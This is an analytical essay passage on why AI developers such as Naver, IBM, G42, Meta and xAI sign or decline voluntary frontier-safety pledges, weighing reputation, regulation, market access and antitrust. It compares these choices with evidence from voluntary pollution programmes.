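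A list of only weak companies would soon lose its prestige if people were watching. Employers in Spence's model see how their recruits perform and adjust what they pay, and observers of AI could likewise learn that a signature meant weakness. A laggard is better off when strong companies sign too. If half the signatories are strong and outsiders can't tell which, they will value each signatory at the average, 1.5, which is half a point more than a weak company is worth and half a point less than a strong one is worth.

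All this assumes that outsiders can't see capability directly, but specialists often can. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Inference AI Model Listed on Global Benchmark* reported that a Naver model scored 44 points on an international index in December 2025, when the best models from Google and OpenAI scored 73. Nobody who knows those scores would mistake Naver for a leader because it signed, but a signature can mislead people who don't look them up, who may include ministers, general reporters and some corporate buyers.

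A signature could instead show that a company is careful, because a careful developer can keep a safety promise more easily than a careless one can. Spence allowed for this kind of possibility, noting that the same qualification may be a useful signal for one job and not for another. But the signature is only evidence of care if the company could break the promise. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, a brief on government policy, describes pledges as credible when the people who make them would suffer political, reputational or financial harm if they backed down. A company far behind the frontier can't back down from a duty that never applies to it, so its signature is weak evidence of care as well as of capability.

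### What the five companies build

None of the five companies was competing to lead the capability rankings when it signed at Seoul, and none has moved toward doing so since.

| Company | What it was building in May 2024 | What it has built since |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Phone features sold as Galaxy AI, using its own Gauss models and Google's Gemini | More AI that runs directly on phones and household devices |
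| Naver | HyperCLOVA X, a language model designed for Korean | Search and shopping assistants that combine its own models with other companies' |
| IBM | Granite, a family of small open models for business, and software for supervising AI | Later Granite models, still small, and the same kind of software |
| G42 | Jais, a language model for Arabic and English, and data centres | Larger data centres, including a campus in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI |
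| Inflection AI | Pi, a chatbot | Customised AI systems for businesses |

Inflection is the only one of the five that had recently been close to the frontier. When it signed the White House pledge in July 2023, it had just raised $1.3 billion and was assembling a cluster of 22,000 of Nvidia's best chips. By the time it signed at Seoul, most of the staff who were going to use those chips had left for Microsoft. In November 2024, its new chief executive, Sean White, told TechCrunch that the company was no longer trying to compete on next-generation models.

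Inflection therefore signed once when it had a fair chance of building a frontier model and again when it had very little chance. The second signature fits the decision rule easily. The first suggests that the company expected to benefit considerably from appearing beside Google and OpenAI at the White House, or that it intended to keep its promises. In 2024 it gave safety as its reason for signing. Reid Hoffman, one of its founders, called the Seoul commitments a crucial step in managing severe risks and said he looked forward to discussing Inflection's framework at the next summit.

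G42 has moved towards supplying computing power. It still builds some models, but K2 Think, the reasoning model it released with an Abu Dhabi university in September 2025, has only 32 billion parameters and is based on an Alibaba model. The Seoul list includes G42 but not Alibaba.

### Reputation

A signatory list puts a small company's name next to a famous one, and reporters copy the list. Tech Monitor (2024) opened its article on Seoul with "Google, Samsung and Zhipu.ai", as though the three were peers, but later called Naver, Zhipu and two others "smaller AI players". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* said the new signatories included key organisations in the development of frontier models, and gave Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute as one example. An unknown company gains most from this coverage because readers had no opinion of it before.

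IBM has an unusual commercial reason to care about its reputation for responsible AI. Since late 2023 it has sold watsonx.governance, software that helps other companies track their AI models, monitor them for problems and document legal compliance. A supplier of such tools would look odd if it refused to make safety promises itself. IBM also benefits when more of its customers feel obliged to supervise their AI.

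IBM has signed often enough to fit this account. It signed the White House pledge, both Seoul pledges and the EU Code, more than any of the other four.

The sales motive is an inference. At Seoul, Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, said that effective regulation together with corporate accountability would let businesses and society benefit from AI. IBM published principles for trustworthy AI in 2018, five years before it had this product to sell, so the product may have strengthened a habit the company already had.

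Reputation explains Samsung's decision to sign less well, because hundreds of millions of people own its products and probably few of them have heard of the Seoul commitments. Its chairman, Lee Jae-yong, gave something like a reason in a virtual speech to the summit. According to The Asia Business Daily's *JY Attending AI Seoul Summit*, he said Samsung would join international efforts to create "safe, innovative, and inclusive" AI.

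Samsung has since done little to publicize its place among frontier developers. Samsung's *AI Ethics*, a company web page last updated in June 2026, records that it joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge, the less demanding text, and fulfilled that pledge by announcing a safety framework. The page does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. If Samsung had signed them to look like a frontier developer, it would probably have advertised the signature. A simpler explanation, though also a guess, is that the summit took place in Samsung's home country, Samsung's chairman was speaking there, and refusing would have been more awkward than agreeing.

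### Regulation

The EU Code offers the clearest regulatory gain, because the benefits are in writing. The European Commission promises signatories lighter paperwork, more legal certainty, and enforcement focused on whether they follow the Code. For the first year, from August 2025 to August 2026, it also promised to treat signatories that had not yet put every measure in place as acting in good faith.

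A company that doesn't sign the Code must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. The Commission expects the company to explain its measures, for instance by comparing them point by point with the Code's, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, adds that the Commission may treat following the Code as a mitigating factor when it sets fines.

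Lawyers and researchers disagree about how much protection this gives. CSET described the Code as giving a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a signatory that follows it is obeying the law. *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), by another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, says the Code gives no such presumption. The Act supports Mishcon de Reya. It reserves the presumption for harmonised standards, the formal technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies can still rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, which makes their case easier to present but doesn't guarantee that regulators will accept it.

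Signing costs little because the duties come from the Act and bind signatories and non-signatories alike. As the Commission puts it, "The Code does not impose obligations". For the transparency and copyright chapters, q is 1 for any company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe, but the extra cost of signing is only the difference between following the Code and complying another way. A company with a small legal department may well spend less following a ready-made form than devising its own method, which would make K negative.

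IBM shows how this works for a company far from the frontier. Its Granite 3.0 model of October 2024 had about 8 billion parameters and learned from about 12 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) ≈ 5.8 × 10^23 operations.

That is above 10^23, where the transparency and copyright duties begin according to CSET, and about one-seventeenth of the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. Going by that model, IBM has paperwork that the Code can simplify and none of the heavy safety duties. That alone makes signing easy to justify, though IBM has not publicly given it as its motive.

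The other four companies are not among the signatories that the European Commission listed in September 2026, although any provider can apply. Their absence suggests that companies far behind the frontier look for a specific benefit before signing, rather than signing every easy pledge for publicity, and that those with no general-purpose model to sell in Europe see little benefit in the Code. Samsung's absence is harder to explain, because it sells AI features to European phone owners. It may consider its own models too small to count, or think that Google is responsible for the models Samsung buys from it, but it has not given a reason.

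Heading off laws, another motive people suspect, gives a company far behind the frontier only a weak reason to sign a voluntary pledge. A government that can point to promises from industry may feel less pressure to legislate, but one more signature hardly changes what a parliament does, and companies that don't sign benefit from any delay too. Laws on frontier models also tend not to cover companies this far behind. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, over 170 times what it took to train Granite 3.0.

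Companies far behind the frontier have more to gain from where a future law sets its limits. Every pledge that confines duties to frontier models makes it more natural for legislators to do the same, which would exempt smaller developers. IBM has publicly argued for a different limit with a similar effect. In May 2023, IBM's Christina Montgomery told a US Senate committee that Congress should regulate risky uses of AI, not the technology itself. Nobody has shown that IBM signed any pledge to advance that policy.

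The pledges' supporters described them as preparation for legislation, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that companies signed to prevent it. The White House presented its 2023 commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, welcomed the Seoul text because it would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

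### Market access

Of the Seoul signatories far behind the frontier, G42 had the most at stake in its relations with the United States. It needed Nvidia's most advanced chips for its data centres, and from 2023 American rules required a licence to export them to the United Arab Emirates. Members of Congress had also raised concerns about its links with Chinese companies. G42 sold its Chinese investments and agreed to remove Chinese equipment, and on 16 April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in the company. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about security and the responsible use of AI.

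G42 signed the Seoul commitments five weeks later. It was trying to persuade Washington that it belonged with American firms, and a public promise alongside Microsoft, OpenAI and Google was an easy way to add to its case. Its stated reason is at least compatible with that motive. Kiril Evtimov, G42's chief technology officer, did not mention chips but said the company was proud to join "this coalition of companies" and spoke of the power of international collaboration.

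G42's signature at Seoul cannot have secured the Microsoft deal, which came first. When the US Commerce Department authorised G42 in November 2025 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, it attached security and reporting conditions, which are the sort of assurance that export officials can inspect. M in the decision rule was potentially enormous for G42, but the part that depended on signing at Seoul was probably small. Because signing had almost no expected downside, even a small benefit was enough to justify it.

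Naver's market is governments and companies that want what it calls sovereign AI, meaning models that a country controls itself and that suit its own language and culture. Its showpiece was HyperCLOVA X. A description of the model on Futurium, a European Commission platform, emphasizes its training on more than 20 years of Korean blogs, forums and questions from Naver's users. Having built a model for Korean, Naver can offer to build them for other languages. In September 2024 it agreed to work with Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority on projects including an Arabic language model, and in May 2025 it announced a partnership with a Thai company, Siam AI Cloud, to build one for Thai.

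Foreign governments buying a national AI system will want to know that it is safe, and many will not be able to judge for themselves. A signature that puts the seller on the same list as OpenAI gives officials something to show their ministers. The Korean press linked safety to exports soon after the Seoul summit. The Asia Business Daily headlined its report on the safety framework that Naver published in June 2024 *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI*. Naver does not appear to have given exports as a reason for signing, and neither the Saudi nor the Thai partner has publicly tied its deal to the Seoul list.

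### Whether they mean it, or expect to catch up

The five companies might also have signed for reasons other than their own advantage, the only motive considered so far. Perhaps they think AI is dangerous and wanted to support common rules, or they expected to build frontier models one day and wanted to be bound by the time they did.

The evidence of sincerity is strongest for Naver. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs*, published a month before the Seoul summit, reported that the company had run a red team since 2021. Naver published its framework within weeks of signing, months before the deadline. Naver says the dangers the framework addressed included "severe disempowerment of the human species", a phrase that a marketing department would be unlikely to choose.

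The framework also included rules for frontier models. It sorted AI systems into tiers, and Naver undertook to review any in the frontier tier every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. If a risk was serious enough, Naver would delay deployment until it had dealt with the problem. But the framework set no review cycle for "hyperscale AI", a label Naver had often used for its own large models. If HyperCLOVA X was in that category, the frontier rules applied to a kind of system Naver did not yet have, much as the Seoul commitments did.

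Two years later, NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) shifted the focus from frontier models to services, on the grounds that Naver now builds products from a mixture of its own and other companies' models. Staff are to judge each service by its effects on physical safety, economic value and unjust discrimination, and the new classification has no separate category for loss of control. This can still be serious safety work, since Naver opened an AI Safety Center in March 2026 and the new framework gives Naver's board the final decision. But the change is evidence against the idea that Naver signed to prepare for building a frontier model, because a company that expected to reach the frontier soon would have had reason to keep its rules for frontier models.

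Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is stronger evidence for the same conclusion. It covers AI that runs on consumer electronics. The company tests its models against public benchmarks for toxicity, bias and truthfulness, and its red team looks for security weaknesses. These checks are sensible for AI on a phone, but the framework doesn't set a threshold at which a risk would become intolerable, which signatories at Seoul promised to do. In an article on its research, Samsung (2025) again described its direction as putting AI on devices. The company may care a great deal about the safety of its products and never have intended to build the kind of model that the commitments cover.

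G42 is a mixed case. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, including G42 and Naver but not Samsung, IBM or Inflection. A company with no frontier model did not strictly have to write a policy about severe risks, so writing one is some evidence of good faith. But a company courting American officials would also have had good reason to write one.

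The decision rule can include sincerity as a term S, the value that a company puts on safety for its own sake, so that the company signs when R + G + M + S > q × K. When q × K is close to zero, even a tiny S or R is enough, so a company that worries constantly about AI and one that simply wants its logo on a government website will both sign. A leader whose q × K is 20 and whose R + G + M is 8 signs only if S is more than 12, so its signature is much better evidence that it cares about safety.

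A company that expects to catch up needs a stronger reason to sign than one that has given up, because its expectation raises q and with it the expected cost. The imaginary laggard, which stood to gain 8, would stop signing if it thought its chance of reaching the frontier was above 40%, unless it also cared about safety or had already begun the work.

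## Why capable developers do not sign

Leading developers have more reason to refuse a safety pledge than companies far behind the frontier, because its duties cover models they already build. But a developer can be missing from a list without having refused to sign, and there is no public record of a refusal for most of those missing.

Developers count as capable here if their models are within about a year of the best model on measured capability. The capable developers that have each left at least one text unsigned include Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Microsoft and Amazon are borderline because they build large models of their own but are better known for selling access to other companies' models.

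### Four kinds of absence

| Kind of absence | What would establish it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never asked | The list was by invitation, and the organiser or the company confirms that no invitation went out | No confirmed case on the main lists |
| Asked and refused | The company had an invitation or an open form, and says that it will not sign | Meta and the EU Code |
| Signed in part | The organiser records which parts the company accepted | xAI and the EU Code |
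| Bound by another route | A law or a separate agreement gives the company the same duty for the same models | Large developers under California's SB 53 |

A government can leave companies out by not telling them the terms. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that on 4 August 2026 officials told a handful of technology firms that the government would not publish a new framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. People in the industry worried that firms outside the briefing would not opt in because they knew too little about the framework. If such a firm never joins, its absence is evidence that it was not briefed rather than evidence of its attitude to safety.

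Developers can also take on safety obligations through contracts or laws. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to share early versions of their models with the US government before release, and a centre in the Commerce Department will lead the testing, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. If Microsoft later did not sign a pledge on testing before release, it would still be doing much of what the signatories had promised.

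California's SB 53 comes closest to replacing a pledge. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the law has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework since 1 January 2026. They must also report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar rules with a 72-hour reporting limit. Publishing a framework was the central promise at Seoul, so a company covered by SB 53 now has that duty whether or not it signed.

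A company can fit two rows of the table, as Meta does: it refused to sign the EU Code and must also comply with the AI Act. An alternative route determines what a company must do, but it explains why the company didn't sign only if the company gives it as the reason. None of the capable non-signers seems to have done so.

When a company says nothing about a commitment that any company could sign, its reason for not signing is harder to determine. It had the chance to sign, so "never asked" is wrong, but it may have objected, its lawyers may still have been reading the text, or nobody there may have thought the matter important.

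### Meta and the EU Code

Meta's refusal to sign the EU Code is the clearest case because the company announced it and gave reasons. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, posted the decision on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) quotes Meta's objections that the Code creates "legal uncertainties for model developers" and that some of its measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kaplan also sided with some 40 large businesses that had petitioned for a pause, and warned that the rules would throttle frontier AI in Europe.

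European officials replied that signing was voluntary but companies still had to obey the law. TechInformed cites EU sources as saying that companies that did not sign the Code would have to show in other ways that they met their obligations. Meta therefore still had to meet its duties under the AI Act after refusing to sign, and it gave up the lighter paperwork the Commission offers signatories.

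So refusing could save Meta only the difference in cost between following the Code and complying with the Act by its own method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Code would cost Meta $20 million and its own method $14 million. Refusing would save $6 million, so Meta should refuse unless signing is worth more than that. If Kaplan was right that parts of the Code go beyond the Act, refusing would save money because a non-signatory can leave those parts out.

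Kaplan's post did not identify which measures he thought went too far, so his claim is hard to check. Google had similar complaints and signed anyway. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, objected to departures from EU copyright law, to steps that would slow approvals, and to requirements that might expose trade secrets. Jackson reports that a group representing Apple, Google and Meta had also asked for a postponement of at least two years, which the EU rejected. Microsoft signed too, although one of its vice-presidents, Nanna-Louize Linde, said the AI Act "would benefit from simplification".

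Legal objections alone therefore don't explain why Meta was the one to refuse. Meta had been in open conflict with European regulators for longer. In 2024 it joined Spotify, SAP, Ericsson and Klarna in a letter complaining that inconsistent decisions left it unsure which data it could use to train its models. Refusing publicly added weight to that campaign. Meta may have refused partly to put pressure on Brussels, but this is an inference. The reasons Kaplan stated were the legal ones, along with his support for the petition.

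Meta had signed pledges at the White House in 2023 and at Seoul in 2024, and its chief executive drafted the White House accord in 2026, so it was not refusing pledges in general.

### How to count xAI's partial signature

On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Meta's announcement, xAI said it would sign only the Code's chapter on safety and security. The company said it supported AI safety, but called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach (Shah, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, Reuters).

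xAI's later conduct supports this explanation. In December 2025 it sued California over a law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, the kind of duty it had declined to sign up to in Europe.

xAI signed only the safety chapter of the Code, and Meta could have done the same. Since it didn't, copyright and transparency were probably not its only objections, although it may have refused to sign any part of the Code on principle.

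A count of companies that accept the whole Code should exclude xAI, but a count of frontier AI developers that have accepted Europe's safety measures should include it as a full signatory, because it signed every part that deals with severe risks. Leaving it out of the second count would lower recall because of a dispute about copyright.

Counting xAI as half a signatory, or as a third because it signed one chapter of three, produces a total that is not useful for either question. It would also treat the chapters as equally demanding, when the safety chapter requires by far the most from a company with a highly capable model. xAI has very likely promised more work on severe risks than Fastweb, an Italian telecoms operator that is a full signatory.

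It is best to count the signatories of each chapter separately. The European list of September 2026 has 21 signatories each for the transparency and copyright chapters. The total for the safety chapter is less certain because the Commission does not show which of the smaller signatories apply that chapter to any model, but xAI should certainly be counted.

### Washington and Paris

In the autumn of 2026, two governments published seemingly competing lists of signatories within six weeks of each other. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord in September but not the Paris Call in November. Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both, and Amazon signed neither.

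The US government did not sign in Paris either, although the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Google and Meta do not appear to have given a reason for not signing, so it is unclear whether they were following Washington.

The signatory lists do not show that loyalty to Washington kept companies off the Paris list. If it had, companies that signed Trump's accord should be missing from Paris more often than those that did not. Of the eight American companies with a senior figure at the White House lunch, six signed the accord, and four of those six (67%) are missing from the Paris list. One of the two that did not sign the accord (50%) is also missing. These numbers are too small for the difference to be meaningful. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both, and nobody has reported that the administration punished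 either for it.

The differences between the texts could matter more than who the hosts are. Under the White House accord, companies hire auditors and set up committees, and no government supervises them. The Prime Minister of Canada's copy of the Paris Call commits signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Signatories also agree to build a public repository, which could hold test methods and results. A company that dislikes foreign regulators therefore has good reason to prefer the White House accord.

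That explanation fits Meta, which had already refused to sign the EU Code, and partly fits xAI. It fits Google badly, because Google signed the whole Code and accepted far more detailed European supervision than the Paris Call requires.

Google and Meta may also have had less opportunity to sign in Paris. About 50 people joined the discussions, and Stanciuc names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft among them. All three companies signed. President Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments from everyone on priorities such as independent evaluation and sharing alerts about serious incidents. If Google was in the meeting, he may have been counting a spoken commitment from a company that never signed. The declaration remains open, so either company could still join.

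Microsoft's absence from the White House accord is no easier to explain, since Stan reported that Satya Nadella was at the lunch. Microsoft may have thought its testing agreement with the Commerce Department was enough, though Google and xAI have the same agreement and both signed. Nadella may have wanted more time, since the accord requires changes to a company's board. That would explain Microsoft's absence in September but not in December, when only the same six companies accepted dates for external audits. Microsoft may have disliked putting its name to a rival's draft, but this is a guess.

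Microsoft and Amazon may also have expected to lose little by waiting. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. If it did, non-signers would have the same duties as signers. Amazon has signed the EU Code and the Seoul commitments, so it has no general objection to pledges. It does not appear to have explained its absence from either newer list.

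### The antitrust suit

Competition law may give leading developers another reason to avoid joint commitments. On 18 September 2026, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (the merged company that includes xAI) and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement, and they want to represent all paid subscribers in the United States (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press).

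The plaintiffs allege that most of the agreement took place on 12 September. That day Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development for safety, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly agreed. The plaintiffs also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. The plaintiffs argue that if the main rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition, subscribers get less for their money.

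They object to competitors restraining themselves together, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law.

American antitrust law makes the same distinction. Companies can legally make similar decisions separately, so plaintiffs normally have to prove that competitors reached an agreement, and then that the agreement restrained competition unreasonably. In the September case, the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement from an essay and some replies. A document signed by several rivals would make an agreement much easier to prove.

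The potential damages are large because a successful plaintiff can recover three times the loss, and a court can hold any one defendant responsible for the whole sum. Suppose that 20 million subscribers pay $240 a year each, and that a joint pledge makes the service 1% less valuable to them:

loss: 20 million × $240 × 1% = $48 million a year

tripled: 3 × $48 million = $144 million

expected cost, if the plaintiffs have a 5% chance of winning: 0.05 × $144 million = $7.2 million

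The companies also pay legal fees, even if they win. These figures are invented, but they show how a weak claim can still cancel out a modest gain from signing. A company far behind the frontier has few subscribers and no influence over the pace of the field, so nobody is likely to sue it for slowing progress. Lawsuits of this kind would therefore discourage the strongest developers most and leave the lists with a larger share of weak ones.

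The legal risk of signing depends on what a company promises. A company that agrees to test its models or publish a safety framework can still develop them as fast as it likes. The Seoul signatories promised to stop work on a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, but each company helps set its own thresholds and applies them on its own. An agreement among companies to limit how fast they develop models would be much easier to challenge in court. Companies worried about lawsuits might still sign, but insist on promises that are vaguer or more specific to each company.

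No company appears to have cited this suit as a reason not to sign a commitment, and the defendants' behaviour suggests that it did not deter them much. All four signed the White House accord eleven days after the plaintiffs filed, and Anthropic and OpenAI then signed the Paris Call. Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the accord, are not defendants.

Some executives had raised the general problem before the suit. Amodei wrote in the essay that it would help if the government issued "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That is some evidence that they took the legal risk of a slowdown seriously,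 though a slowdown goes well beyond anything in the main lists.

AI companies seeking an antitrust exemption have found some support in Congress, but strong opposition both there and in the administration. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes one attempt to change the law. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The administration used the phrase "moat-digging", which implies that the leading companies want protection from smaller rivals. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

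Lawyers disagree about whether the companies need an exemption from antitrust law. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether the law should treat an agreement to slow down for safety as ordinary cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, favour a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. If Miller is right, antitrust law is a weak reason for a company not to sign an ordinary testing pledge.

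### Chinese developers

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the Seoul list. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are, though none of them is clearly more capable than the three missing companies. Britain and South Korea have not published their invitations, and none of the missing companies seems to have explained its absence, so the available evidence does not show whether they refused or were never invited.

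The evidence on why developers did not sign is circumstantial and differs by company. The organisers knew of Alibaba, which appears on Britain's list of participants for the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They are therefore unlikely to have overlooked it, though they may have decided not to ask it.

DeepSeek was much less prominent outside China when the first companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. It became famous after releasing its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Britain added MiniMax and 01.AI to the list 18 days later. AI officials in London had heard of DeepSeek by then, but if the organisers had approached the new signatories weeks or months earlier, DeepSeek could have missed that round too. Moonshot was only 14 months old at the time of the summit, and its first widely admired open model came out in July 2025, after the last update to the list.

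The EU Code allows a partial check, because any provider can ask to sign it. TechInformed reported in August 2025 that no Chinese companies had signed, and that was still true in September 2026. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI were absent, as were DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. That all six made the same choice when they had the same opportunity suggests that invitations, rather than attitudes to safety, separated them at Seoul. The evidence is weak because the EU Code is tied to a law and the Seoul text is not, so a company might reasonably accept one and avoid the other.

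In China, DeepSeek and Alibaba were among 17 companies that signed the "Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments" in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance, as Zhang and colleagues record.

Chinese law also requires providers of public chatbots to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. These requirements only partly substitute for the Seoul commitments. Zhang and colleagues find that the Chinese rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security, and much less with catastrophic risks. A company can comply without deciding what level of danger would make it stop.

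### Does refusing mean a company cares less about safety?

A company that refuses a safety pledge may still value safety highly. Critics often assume that it cares little about safety, and the decision rule for signing gives this some support, because a company that values safety highly will accept greater disadvantages to sign. The imaginary leader would sign only if it valued safety for its own sake at more than 12. But with an added expected legal cost of 7, it would refuse even at 18.

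Published safety policies are one way to test the assumption. By July 2025, when companies had to decide whether to sign the EU Code, seven American developers had each written a policy on severe risks, at least in draft. The table compares what those policies covered then.

| Company | EU Code | Chemical or biological weapons | Cyberattacks | AI that escapes control or automates AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
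| Amazon | Signed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Signed | Yes | Monitored, with no threshold | Yes |
| Google | Signed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Signed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Signed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Yes | Yes | Yes, in draft |
| Meta | Refused | Yes | Yes | No |

Meta, the only company to refuse outright, was also the only one whose policy did not cover AI that escapes control or automates AI research. This fits the critics' view, but it also suggests a less damning explanation. The Code requires signatories to assess loss of control, so signing would have meant more new work for Meta than for the others. Meta's policy also suggests that the company had some interest in safety, because it promised to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that Meta could not reduce.

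Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the White House accord, which Meta's chief executive drafted, although their 2025 policies covered more kinds of danger than Meta's. Anyone who took a missing signature as a sign of low concern would have ranked Meta below the other two companies in August 2025 and above them in October 2026.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, graded eight developers on safety in December 2025, and the three full signatories of the EU Code scored higher than the other five. Among the full signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google a C. Among the others, Meta, xAI, Zhipu and DeepSeek each received a D, and Alibaba a D−. Part of the gap may be a result of signing, since the graders reward published documents and the Code requires companies to write some.

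The same grades show almost no difference between Chinese companies that signed at Seoul and those that did not. Zhipu, which signed, received the same grade as DeepSeek, which did not. Published policies do not distinguish the two groups either, since METR's comparison of 12 companies' frontier safety policies includes no Chinese developer.

DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for dangerous abilities, including copying themselves and helping with cyberattacks, but Zhang and colleagues note that it did not publish the results. Anyone comparing published policies would give DeepSeek no credit for these tests and could not judge their quality.

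## What studies show about who joins voluntary programmes and who keeps the promise

A grade or a published policy shows what a developer does about safety, but not whether signing a pledge affected it. Testing this requires reliable figures on how signatories and non-signatories behaved, ideally from before and after the pledge was signed. Nobody has such figures for AI, but they exist for pollution. Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public register, whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme. Researchers have used the register to study which companies join such programmes and whether they then pollute less.

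### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

The trade association of American chemical makers created the Responsible Care programme in 1989. Five years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14% of the American public thought well of the industry. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices in areas such as waste, worker safety and emergency plans. The association set no targets for emissions, let each firm assess its own progress, and never expelled a firm for falling short.

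In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox followed about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each factory's emissions from its workforce and line of business, and classed a factory as dirty for its type if it emitted more than predicted.

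Firms were more likely to join if they had dirty factories, were large or had well-known names. King and Lenox measured how well known a firm was by asking business students which companies they recognised. They suggest that dirty firms joined because membership worked like insurance, since after an accident a member could show that it had followed the industry's accepted practice. They inferred this motive from who joined and did not ask firms for their reasons.

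Members improved no faster than non-members and may have improved more slowly. After the programme began, the yearly rate at which firms cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. Members also fell behind on a measure that ranks each firm against others in its line of business, but that difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time. They are therefore more confident that joining did not help than that it did harm. They also warn that members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier than they were relative to non-members.

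Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. A researcher who studied only members could easily have credited Responsible Care with progress that other firms were making without it.

### The dispute over the 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its first voluntary programme, 33/50, in 1991. It aimed to cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Companies that joined got certificates and good publicity. They did not have to accept a target of their own, and they could leave without penalty.

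The EPA also kept a record of whom it invited. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, report that it wrote first to the roughly 600 companies with the largest releases, then to 5,000 more, and later to another 2,500. About 1,300 joined, or 16% of those invited, and they accounted for more than 60% of the releases in 1988. Researchers can therefore tell which companies were invited but did not join. They can't tell whether DeepSeek, which is missing from the Seoul commitments, was invited to sign.

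Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical firms and adjusted for the fact that participants had chosen to join. They found that joining led to a statistically significant fall in toxic releases between 1991 and 1993. Joining also lowered firms' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profitability. This is a much better result than King and Lenox found for Responsible Care in the same industry and in overlapping years. One possible reason is that 33/50 set a numerical goal for 17 named chemicals, while Responsible Care dealt with how a firm should organise itself.

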